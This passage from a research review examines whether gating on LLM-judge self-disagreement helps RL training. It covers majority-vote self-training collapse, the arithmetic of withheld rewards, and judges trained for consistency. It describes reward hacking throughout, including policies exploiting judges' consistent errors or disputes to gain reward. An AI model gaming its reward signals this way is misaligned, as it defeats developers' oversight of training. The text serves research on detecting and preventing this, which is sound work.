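A gate that withholds disputed verdicts might not catch these mistakes at all. A probability of 0.96 falls below a threshold of 0.98 every time the developer repeats the same prompt, so the verdicts don't conflict. Rewording the prompt might push some answers over the threshold, but catching most of the mistakes may not be enough. Llama refused 85% of the category after only four rejections out of twelve.

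Policies should learn patterns of mistakes, but not isolated ones, from any gate's accepted set, because this depends on what the policy can recognise and not on how the judge reached its verdict. The size of the effect may differ, since the policies tested were small, their answers were a few words long, and a penalty kept them close to their starting point. The researchers also tried to test the effect on open-ended requests, but couldn't because the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate on any category.

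Another way to teach abstention is to leave the threshold at 0.5 and raise the reward for "I don't know". With a reward of 0.85, Llama refused only 1% of former capitals, but it answered 26% of new questions wrongly, compared with 3% under the strict judge. These figures come from one or two runs.

### Rewarding a policy for agreeing with itself

Yue and Vance also trained policies without a judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over two policies and three sets of questions, this came within 0.2 points of training with the real answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above:

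| Policy and questions | Untrained | Answer key | Own vote | Agreement at which answers are right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 65.3 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 13 of 32 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 63.3 | 69.3 | 65.9 | 29 of 32 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 50.7 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 23 of 32 |
| Llama, PopQA | 80.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 8 of 32 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 78.8 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 16 of 32 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 61.1 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 14 of 32 |

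The policies also kept most of the former capitals, refusing 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of those they had known.

The answer key was a weak baseline on NQ-open. It wrongly rejected more than a third of correct answers, and four of the six Qwen runs that used it ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. The table leaves out those four runs.

The clear failure is Qwen on TriviaQA, where answers that 20 to 25 samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time. The reward therefore taught the policy to answer when it should have abstained. Raising the required agreement to 27 samples closed the gap with the answer key, but choosing that number requires some labelled questions.

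### What happens when this training goes on for longer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, review methods that train a model without labels and reach a less favourable conclusion. They show that these methods sharpen what the model already believes. Suppose a policy gives its most common answer with probability *p*, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy, the best possible update raises the probability to

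*p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

With β = 1, a probability of 60% becomes 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates cover only part of each step, but the probability still approaches 100% as long as the most common answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right.

He et al. trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On about 17,000 problems, accuracy under majority-vote training at first matched accuracy under training with an answer key, but then fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

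*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a policy was rewarded for matching its own majority answer. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, because it learned to answer nearly every problem with "1". Its answers would have shown almost no disagreement for a gate to detect.

### Why one study succeeded and the other found collapse

The two studies have consistent findings about what the policy learns. In Yue and Vance's task, the policy had to learn when to answer, and agreement among the untrained policy's samples already contained most of that information. The real answer key added little. Policies trained with it scored 0.8 points lower than the untrained policy did when it sampled 32 answers and abstained as often as they did, on the questions where its samples agreed least. Knowledge from the key corrected only about one answer in a hundred.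 Matching the key was therefore easier than it would be on a task where the policy has to find better answers.

On mathematics, rewarding a model with the answer key can improve accuracy more than rewarding it with its own vote. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3 4B for 20 steps with each reward. The accuracy of its majority answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with its own vote and to 84.5% with the key.

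The timing of the vote also matters. Yue and Vance fixed the vote before training, so a policy that drifted towards a wrong answer could not change the answer key to match. He et al. took new votes as the policy changed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), fixing the votes in advance made training much more stable and gave about the same performance. But Wilson et al. found that votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, yet delivered far less of the update that an answer key would produce.

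Yue and Vance's reward also did not push the policy towards its most common answer when agreement was low, and their runs lasted only 120 steps. Duration is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed after about 40 steps in tests by He and colleagues. Small datasets can also prevent collapse. Their training runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but runs on 512 or more did not. The abstention study used 750 questions, too many for this protection, so longer runs might have failed.

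### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that add up

Majority voting can work even when many majorities are wrong. Suppose the right answer is 10, and eight attempts give 12 three times, 10 once and four other numbers once each. The majority answer, 12, is wrong, but the four other wrong answers correctly receive zero, so half the rewards are right. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case where only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. This protection disappears as the policy settles on one answer.

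The remaining mistakes can also cancel across questions. Wilson and colleagues flipped some of an answer key's rewards, either at random or by a shared rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. They then estimated how closely the average update matched the direction of an update with the correct rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a negative value means the update points away from it:

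| Rewards flipped | At random | By a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 come from sampling error. Majority-vote rewards scored 0.997 because their mistakes were mostly specific to individual questions. By contrast, the mistakes with the rejected capitals all pushed the policy to abstain on the same kind of question.

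Taking more samples from a policy, like rerunning a judge, does not remove consistent mistakes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that downweights split votes by making more cautious updates. It matched or beat the best comparable method in 24 of 30 settings, but it can't correct a majority that stays wrong however many samples the policy produces.

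Even a weak outside check can help with those majorities. *Checking the Checkers* describes a tool that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved. Using its verdicts to weight the votes improved on plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to filter out answers made results worse. In another experiment, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

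## How could a trained model exploit the gate?

A policy can exploit the gate in two ways. It can give weak answers that make the judge contradict itself, and so avoid the low score they would otherwise get, or it can give bad answers that the judge approves every time, and so earn full reward. Which earns more depends on how much reward the gate gives when the judge disagrees with itself. No published study appears to have trained a policy against a self-disagreement gate and measured whether the policy learned to exploit it. The concern therefore rests on arithmetic and on experiments with similar rewards.

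### What a disputed answer earns

Suppose an answer would score *s*, and the gate closes on it with probability *g* because the judge contradicts itself. If a closed gate pays *c*, the answer's expected reward is

(1 − *g*) × *s* + *g* × *c*

When *c* is higher than *s*, an answer earns more the harder it is to judge. For example, if every disputed answer gets 0.5, an answer that would otherwise score 0.2 earns 0.35 on average when the gate closes half the time. When *c* is lower than *s*, disputes lower the answer's reward, and the policy does best with answers that the judge consistently approves, including those it consistently approves by mistake.

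A GRPO gate that withholds reward sets *c* to the mean of the undisputed answers in the group. If that mean is 0.6, an answer scoring 0.2 normally falls 0.4 below it. If the gate closes half the time, the average penalty halves to 0.2. The average credit for a good answer scoring 0.9 also halves, from 0.3 above the mean to 0.15.

Other gates change these incentives. The table shows each answer's expected reward relative to the mean if the gate closes on it half the time and the mean stays at 0.6:

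| What happens to disputed verdicts | Weak answer (0.2) | Good answer (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | −0.40 | +0.30 |
| Withhold (pay the group mean) | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Downweight (move the score halfway to the mean) | −0.30 | +0.23 |
| Fixed penalty (pay zero) | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| Escalate to a judge that scores both correctly | −0.40 | +0.30 |

A fixed penalty stops weak answers from gaining by being hard to judge, but it also teaches the policy to avoid good answers that are hard to judge. Sending these answers to a second judge avoids both problems if that judge is reliable. If the second judge gave the weak answer 0.8, that answer would average only 0.1 below the mean.

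A bad answer that the judge scores 0.9 every time earns 0.30 above the mean in every row, because it never triggers the gate. Without a gate, it ties with the good answer. It comes out 0.15 ahead when the gate withholds reward and 0.45 ahead when the gate applies a fixed penalty. Both gates therefore give consistent errors an advantage over good answers on which the judge sometimes disagrees with itself.

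With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain from a dispute depends on how many of the group's undisputed answers pass. If 90% pass, a disputed answer gains 0.4 more from withholding than from averaging its two verdicts. If only 30% pass, it gains 0.2 less. The policy's incentive to write hard-to-judge answers should therefore be strongest on prompts it already handles well.

### Selection without intent

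All of this can happen even if the policy has no information about the gate. GRPO can make any trait that raises reward more common, as long as the policy sometimes produces it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how this selection works without a gate. They first fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 policy so that it occasionally produced 14 kinds of worthless answer, then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems. For each kind of answer, they calculated the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step:

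exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this kind × share of these the judge accepts

In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit at least one of the judge's flaws. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. The policy's starting habits therefore mattered as well as the judge's weaknesses. Before the fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers were of the kinds that could exploit these flaws, and control runs without the fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

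A gate can change which exploit the policy is likely to find first. Suppose 4% of the policy's answers are bad in a way that the judge accepts at random in half of its runs, and 1.5% are bad in a way that the judge always accepts. With 256 answers per step and no gate, the judge accepts an average of 5.1 bad answers of the first kind and 3.8 of the second. If the gate requires two runs to accept an answer, the first average falls to 2.6 while the second stays at 3.8, so the policy is now likely to find the consistently accepted error first.

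Training can favour consistent errors even without a gate. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy began exploiting a second flaw after the first, and in all six the judge accepted the second more often than the first. Once most answers in a group exploit the first flaw, an answer can beat the group's average only by using something the judge accepts more reliably. In four runs, the researchers blocked one flaw with a rule, and the policy exploited another each time.

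All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard prompts. An undeserved pass on a hard prompt is often the only pass in its group, so it gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy prompt. The incentive to exploit consistent errors may therefore be strongest on hard prompts, and the incentive to cause disputes strongest on easy ones.

### Did withholding reward from over-long answers make them more common?

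The closest experiments on withheld reward concern answers that exceed a length limit. Training software cuts these answers off before they reach a conclusion, so a checker usually gives them a reward of zero, even if the reasoning was sound. Some developers withhold the reward instead, much as a gate does when the judge disagrees with itself.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three treatments in GRPO training on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

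| Treatment of cut-off answers | Share cut off | Accuracy of completed answers | Accuracy of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of zero | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| No update, but still counted in the group mean | In between | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| No update, and left out of the group mean | Rose | Rose | Fell |

The third treatment made the policy better at the answers it finished, but the policy finished fewer answers. The report describes this as what appears to be "a form of reward hacking". The third treatment is also the one most like RaRE's mask, which also keeps a disputed answer's original score from affecting the group.

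A simple model shows why the share of answers whose reward is withheld doesn't fall. Suppose 50% of a policy's answers are good, 30% are plainly bad and 20% are bad but always disputed. If each kind grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage, the good answers replace the plainly bad ones, and the disputed ones stay at 20% because their advantage is zero. The pass rate among undisputed answers rises from 62.5% to 100%. Training then stops because all the remaining rewards are equal, although a fifth of the answers are still bad.

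Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, prove a more general result for PPO, in which a second network called the critic predicts the expected reward and takes the place of the group mean. If cut-off answers affect neither the policy's updates nor the critic's, and the critic is accurate, training maximises

average reward, given that the answer is complete

and nothing directly encourages the policy to complete its answers. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B on coding problems this way, the share of cut-off answers approached 100%. Reward among the completed answers rose, but reward over all answers stayed low.

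Keeping the withheld answers in the baseline restores some of the policy's missing incentive to produce answers that the judge can settle. Suppose a gate withholds a quarter of the verdicts, the accepted answers average 0.6 and the disputed ones would average 0.3. Including the disputed answers lowers the baseline from 0.6 to 0.525, which raises the advantage of every accepted answer by 0.075. If the disputed answers would score higher than the accepted ones, the incentive reverses. Including them isn't a complete remedy, either. Zhou and colleagues found that keeping cut-off answers in the critic's training worked better than dropping them, but two of three runs that relied on this change alone still collapsed.

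Other results on length are mixed. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that masking more of the cut-off answers made outputs grow faster, and that when all of them were masked, performance improved quickly and then declined. In *Part I* (2025), masking led to longer answers at a 20,000-token limit but shorter ones at an 8,000-token limit, which conflicts with the Skywork result. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found masking helpful early in training, but at a limit of about 32,000 tokens, penalising over-long answers produced shorter outputs and better results. *DAPO* (2025) tested masking and proposed a penalty that increases with answer length.

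Withholding reward from one kind of answer can therefore make that kind more common, but only if something else pushes the policy toward it. In the length experiments, longer reasoning probably helped the policy solve problems when it finished in time. A similar push under a judge would require a trait that makes the judge less consistent but raises an answer's score when the judge is consistent. Learning to cause contradictions should also be harder than learning to write long answers, because a length limit applies to every over-long answer, while a judge's contradictions are partly random.

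### When all the reward models agree and are wrong

There is more direct evidence that training pushes a model towards errors that judges make consistently. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on the combined scores of five reward models, in the hope that when one model overrated an answer, the others would correct it. The scores were combined using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. The last of these lowers the reward when the models disagree.

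Combining reward models helped. The researchers used reward models to pick the best of many sampled summaries, then had a larger model compare the pick with the starting policy's summary. The larger model preferred the pick 90% of the time when five separately pretrained reward models were used, and 85% of the time when one was used. But reinforcement learning also moved the policies towards features that all five models overrated. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for an assistant were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the trained policy's answers. In another task, summaries became twice as long. The policies had moved far from the reward models' training examples, to answers where the models all made the same mistake.

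These measurements of lists and length come from policies trained on the average score. Subtracting the standard deviation would probably have made little difference, because a penalty for disagreement has no effect where the models agree, and the choice of formula generally mattered little in the researchers' tests. The models were also small by current standards. But five separately pretrained models should differ more than repeated runs of one judge, so a self-disagreement gate would be even less likely to expose shared mistakes.

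### Penalties for uncertainty

Later methods subtract a penalty for doubt from each reward, so *c* is always below *s* and a policy gains nothing from uncertainty itself. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model that predicts a range of plausible rewards for each answer. The more this range overlaps with those of other answers, the greater the uncertainty:

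penalised reward = predicted reward − penalty strength × uncertainty

With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then declined. With the uncertainty penalty, the policy improved for longer and peaked higher. The uncertainty measure also rose on text unlike the training data, such as mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. A penalty can therefore delay reward hacking when the policy's exploits differ from the reward model's training data.

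*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents after discounting uncertain rewards. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. The method assumes that the possible error in a reward rises with its uncertainty, and a consistent error breaks this assumption. If a judge scores a bad answer 0.9 every time, the measured uncertainty is zero and the answer keeps its full reward. At a penalty strength of 1, the reward for a good answer with the same score but an uncertainty of 0.3 would drop to 0.6.

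In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that caution early in training can lead to more reward hacking later. They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with different settings for how close the model should stay to its starting point, then trained each version on the average score of three reward models. The version with the strictest setting had the most reward hacking by their measure (146, compared with 43 and 31) and the most disagreement between reward models.

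The evidence for this is weak. Three settings would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The researchers measured hacking by how much more reward had improved than accuracy, relative to their starting values. For most of training this measure was negative because accuracy had improved more. The experiment also varied the first round of training and did not penalise disagreement, so it provides little evidence about gates.

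### How exploitation grows under a language-model judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed exploitation through training without a gate. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps they looked at the rubric criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected:

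| Judge used in training | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the policy's reward kept rising after its quality had stopped improving. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score kept improving. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, but larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in reward under the weak judge on medical questions.

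Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often the judges contradicted themselves, so we can't tell how many of the undeserved credits a gate would have caught. Two findings suggest that many would have passed the gate. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, which suggests stable weaknesses more than chance. The two judges also made nearly the same mix of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

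A rubric can also mislead judges that apply it correctly. With the rubric, the three frontier judges preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. If a judge applies an incomplete rubric consistently, repeating the judgment won't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

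### The missing experiment

A direct test would need a judge whose instability the researchers control. It could follow the design in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026). They gave judges known biases so that they could see when a policy began to exploit those biases and test whether an AI agent could detect that moment from training logs.

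Researchers could make a judge give inconsistent verdicts on one recognisable kind of weak answer and consistently approve another. They could then train policies with no gate, with a gate that withholds reward and with a gate that penalises, and count how often each policy produces the two kinds of answer. Based on the arithmetic, withholding should slow the decline of the first kind, at least where most accepted answers pass, and a penalty should speed it up. Neither gate should reduce the second kind. The experiment would also show whether policies can learn to cause disputes at all.

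### Warning signs during training

A developer can watch how often the gate closes, but a change in either direction can be good or bad. More disputes might mean that the policy is drifting towards answers that are hard to judge, or that its answers have become so similar in quality that the judge faces more close calls. Fewer disputes might mean clearer answers or more consistent errors. Only a separate measure of quality can distinguish them:

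| Gate closes | Audited quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More often | Flat or falling, with poor answers among those withheld | The policy is drifting towards disputed answers |
| More often | Rising | Answers are better and closer in quality |
| Less often | Flat or falling while accepted reward rises | The policy is drifting towards consistent errors |
| Less often | Rising | Answers are better and easier to judge |

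The audit must include withheld answers as well as accepted ones, since the accepted answers may look better only because the gate is withholding more answers. Suppose the share of answers the gate accepts falls from 80% to 50%, while the pass rate among accepted answers rises from 70% to 90%. The share of all answers that the gate accepts and the judge passes then falls from 56% to 45%.

Developers should track closure by topic, because the overall rate can hide a large change in one topic. If a topic makes up 5% of prompts and its closure rate rises from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises by only two points. The policies that stopped naming former capitals in Yue and Vance's experiments had ordinary abstention rates overall. A rising closure rate on one topic could also mean that the gate leaves the policy little to learn from on that topic, even if the policy isn't exploiting the gate.

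The clearest sign of consistent errors is accepted reward rising faster than quality. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares judges of AI agents that operate computers, using software checks to determine whether each task was complete. With CUAJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points over 75 training steps, while the pass rate on the software checks rose by only 5.1. With the SeekJudge system, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

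When no software check exists, a stronger judge can serve as an approximate check. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the researchers grade the policy's answers to a separate set of test prompts every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. They track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

But a second judge can miss the problem too. When Zhou trained Gemma 3 12B on mathematics with a judge built on the same model, the judge's pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed near 24%. Zhou also gave the answers from two of those runs to a Qwen3 4B judge that had played no part in the training, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to more than 60%. A narrow gap between two judges is therefore weak reassurance unless people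 or an answer key confirm the verdicts, though a widening gap is still a reason to investigate.

Mahmoud and colleagues found another sign of exploitation that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much the probability it gave those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. With the weak judge, the drop stopped shrinking midway through training, as the frontier judges' scores levelled off. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of those judges' highest score, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training. This measure could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't detect flaws in the rubric itself.

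## Can a judge be trained to be consistent without losing the warning?

Training can make a judge contradict itself less without making it right more often. Some of the errors a gate would have caught then become consistent and pass through it. Training on correct labels reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In one experiment, a judge was rewarded only when it was right in both orders, yet about half of the contradictions it resolved became consistently wrong answers.

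### What can happen to 100 pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and one answer in each pair is better. The judge is right in both orders on 70 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and contradicts itself on 20. Each contradiction contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so the judge's accuracy is 80%. Half of its errors are consistent, compared with 60% in Zhang and colleagues' test on financial questions. The table shows what a gate that withholds contradictions would accept before and after training removes them:

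| | Right in both orders | Contradictory | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy | Errors among accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 12.5% |
| Training settles the 20 evenly | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Training settles 12 of the 20 correctly | 82 | 0 | 18 | 82% | 18% |
| Labels settle all 20 correctly | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 10% |

If training settles the contradictions evenly between right and wrong verdicts, consistent errors double and the gate flags nothing. Even when accuracy improves to 82%, the accepted set is worse than before. The policy's training also changes. If a developer averages the verdicts from both orders, a contradictory pair has no effect on the policy, but a pair that the judge has learned to get wrong pushes it fully in the wrong direction.

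To tell the good outcome from the bad one, the developer needs to count consistent errors per 100 pairs. That count stays at 10 if training on labels resolves the contradictions correctly, but rises to 20 if training resolves half of them correctly and half incorrectly. The share of errors that are consistent rises from 50% to 100% in both cases.

Most studies don't publish this count, but readers can work out whether it rose from the accuracy and contradiction rates. One of the two verdicts in each contradiction is wrong, so consistent errors increase unless accuracy rises by at least half as much as contradictions fall. In the example, contradictions fall by 20, so accuracy has to rise by at least 10 points.

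### Training on labels

An early method was to train the judge on both orders of each pair of answers. Zhu, Wang and Wang (*JudgeLM*, 2023) fine-tuned open models to copy GPT-4's verdicts. They added a copy of each training pair with the answers in the opposite order and GPT-4's scores switched to match. With 3,500 training examples, this raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's consistency when the answers were swapped from 73.5% to 78.9%, but its agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Using 100,000 examples without swapped copies helped more, raising consistency to 82.6% and agreement to 83.7%.

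A judge trained this way can also become more consistent than the model that supplied its labels. The largest JudgeLM model kept its verdict 91.4% of the time when the answers were swapped, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. It therefore gives the same verdict in both orders on some pairs where GPT-4's contradictions would have signalled doubt. Those verdicts may still be good, since on a separate test the model agreed with people 75.2% of the time, against 66.5% for GPT-4.

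*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different contradiction, in which a judge scores answer A higher than answer B when it rates them separately but doesn't choose A when it compares them directly. The paper describes the last stage of training as a reward for stable verdicts across the two modes, but under the formula in its appendix, the reward depends on how well each verdict matches a reference. A comparison earns 2 if it matches the reference scores and 0 otherwise. A rating earns 2 minus its distance from the reference score, with a minimum of 0. The method therefore uses labels, and a judge earns nothing for repeating a wrong comparison.

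After all three stages of training, FairJudge's two modes agreed 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the untrained model. Accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 66.4% to 71.5%. On a separate set with human labels, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.5% without the last stage and to 76.8% with it. Yang and colleagues don't report consistency without the last stage, so its effect on consistency is unknown.

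Here is how these results compare with the accuracy gain needed to keep consistent errors level:

| Training | Fall in contradictions | Accuracy gain needed | Accuracy gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, swapped copies | 5.4 points | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| JudgeLM, 100,000 examples instead of 3,500 | 9.2 points | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| FairJudge, all stages | 4.9 points | 2.5 | 5.2 |

The comparison is rough because these judges can also call ties. Still, it suggests that swapped copies mostly made JudgeLM more consistent in both its errors and its correct verdicts, while more labels and FairJudge's training made the judges better.

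### Reward only when both orders are right

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *J1* to count the consistent errors. They built 22,000 training pairs in which they knew the better answer. For chat prompts, the worse answer responded to an altered version of the prompt, and for mathematics problems, it reached the wrong result. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO to reason about each pair and choose the better answer. One version earned reward for each correct verdict, while another earned it only if its verdicts were correct with the two answers shown in both orders.

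The test used 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The shares right in one order and in neither follow from the published accuracies:

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in one | Right in neither | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 54.4% |
| Reward for each correct verdict | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% | 58.8% |
| Reward only when both are correct | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% | 58.3% |

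The ordinary reward turned about nine percentage points of contradictions into correct verdicts and added almost no consistent errors. The stricter reward made another 10.6 points consistent, with 4.8 right in both orders and 5.8 wrong in both. That is close to the even split in the 100-pair example. A gate that withholds contradictions would accept 71% of this judge's verdicts instead of 61%, but 38% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong instead of 35%.

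This effect is surprising for a reward based on correct labels. It arose perhaps because the judge learned a general habit of ignoring position, which carried over to new pairs, while knowledge of which answer was right did not. The reward is also zero for both a contradiction and two wrong verdicts, so it doesn't discourage the judge from replacing contradictions with pairs of wrong verdicts.

The result may not hold everywhere. On JudgeBench, the stricter reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%, while the share judged correctly in neither order rose only from 27.5% to 28.5%. But JudgeBench has just 350 pairs, and each version of the judge appears to come from one training run.

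Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter. On the larger test, it gave the better answer the higher score in 53.8% of pairs, tied the two in 9.4%, and was wrong on the remaining 36.8%. Counting half the ties as correct, its accuracy was 58.5%, about the same as the judges that compare answers. But swapping the order can't reveal any of its errors, so ties are the only warning left.

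The researchers treat the rise in the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders, from 39.1% to 53.8%, as an improvement. But that share can rise without any gain in accuracy. In the 100-pair example, it rises from 70% to 80% when training makes the judge consistently right on half of the pairs where it had contradicted itself and consistently wrong on the other half.

### Reward for agreeing with itself

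*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels. One model, Qwen3-8B, acts as both policy and judge. It writes four answers to a prompt, then compares each of the six possible pairs four times, twice in each order. The share of comparisons an answer wins is its reward and determines its rank. Each of the 24 verdicts gets +1 if it agrees with that ranking and −1 if it contradicts it.

The order swap is essential to this method. Suppose the judge always picks the answer shown second, and the model's four answers always appear in the order it wrote them. The fourth answer would beat the other three, the third would beat the first two, and the second would beat the first. Every verdict would agree with the resulting ranking and earn +1. With half the comparisons swapped, all four answers would win equally often and no verdict would earn anything. When Ou and colleagues removed the swap,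 their judge developed a preference for the answer shown second.

A judge that always prefers the longer answer would still earn the full reward, so Ou and colleagues control for length separately. They ignore comparisons between answers of very different lengths and give more credit to shorter winners. The average summary grew to more than 1,000 tokens without this control and stayed near 600 with it. Other consistent biases would need their own controls, and the developer would have to know about them first.

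The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, but only to 54.5% when the judge received no reward for coherence. This is indirect evidence that the judge became more useful. However, the researchers didn't test its verdicts against correct labels, and other AI judges measured the policy's gains. The extended version, *SERL* (2025), reports that the judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 and describes this as 80% accuracy in "global consistency". This means that about 80% of verdicts matched a ranking made from those same verdicts, which could happen however accurate or inaccurate the judge was.

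Agreement can work as a reward when the model is already usually right, as when Yue and Vance rewarded policies for matching their own majority answers. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which studied rubric wording, not training, found that clarifying rubrics without labels made different judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

### Which of two contradictory verdicts should change?

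Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, trained a judge to resolve contradictions that arise when it applies several rules. They asked judges whether a response broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, and then asked about each rule in a separate call. A judge that finds a violation in any separate call should also find one when asked about the full set.

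Judges were usually more lenient when they saw all the rules together than when they saw one at a time. For example, a chatbot told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw the full set. Across six judges, the two methods disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem in rubrics, where a verdict on one criterion depends on which others the judge sees.

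Liao and colleagues recorded Gemma 4 31B's verdicts on single rules before training, then used GRPO to reward it when its verdict on the full set of rules matched what those verdicts implied. On new cases, inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so most of the change was in the full-set verdicts, as intended. Its average reasoning length also rose from 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, and it examined individual rules in more depth.

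These cases have no correct labels, so we can't tell whether the judge became more accurate. Judging each rule separately may catch violations that the judge overlooks in a long list, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. If each of 57 rules had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless response would be flagged at least once 68% of the time. Training the judge to match the separate verdicts would then teach it to reject harmless responses.

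Liao and colleagues say that training the separate verdicts to match the full-set verdict would be equally valid. That could reduce inconsistency just as much but produce a more lenient judge. The choice could greatly affect a policy trained on the verdicts, but they leave that effect for future work. Some of the inconsistency may not be error, because surrounding rules can legitimately change how a rule applies. Liao and colleagues found that rewriting the rules to state priorities and exceptions also reduced inconsistency, without changing the judge.

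### How to keep a warning after training

A developer can test for lost warnings by labelling a few hundred pairs and counting how many the judge gets wrong in both orders, before and after training. With 200 pairs and the rates in the 100-pair example, the count would rise from about 20 to 40 if training settled half the contradictions correctly and half incorrectly, and stay near 20 if it settled them all correctly. The pairs should come from the current policy and stay out of the judge's training, because a judge may settle contradictions correctly on its training pairs but not on new ones.

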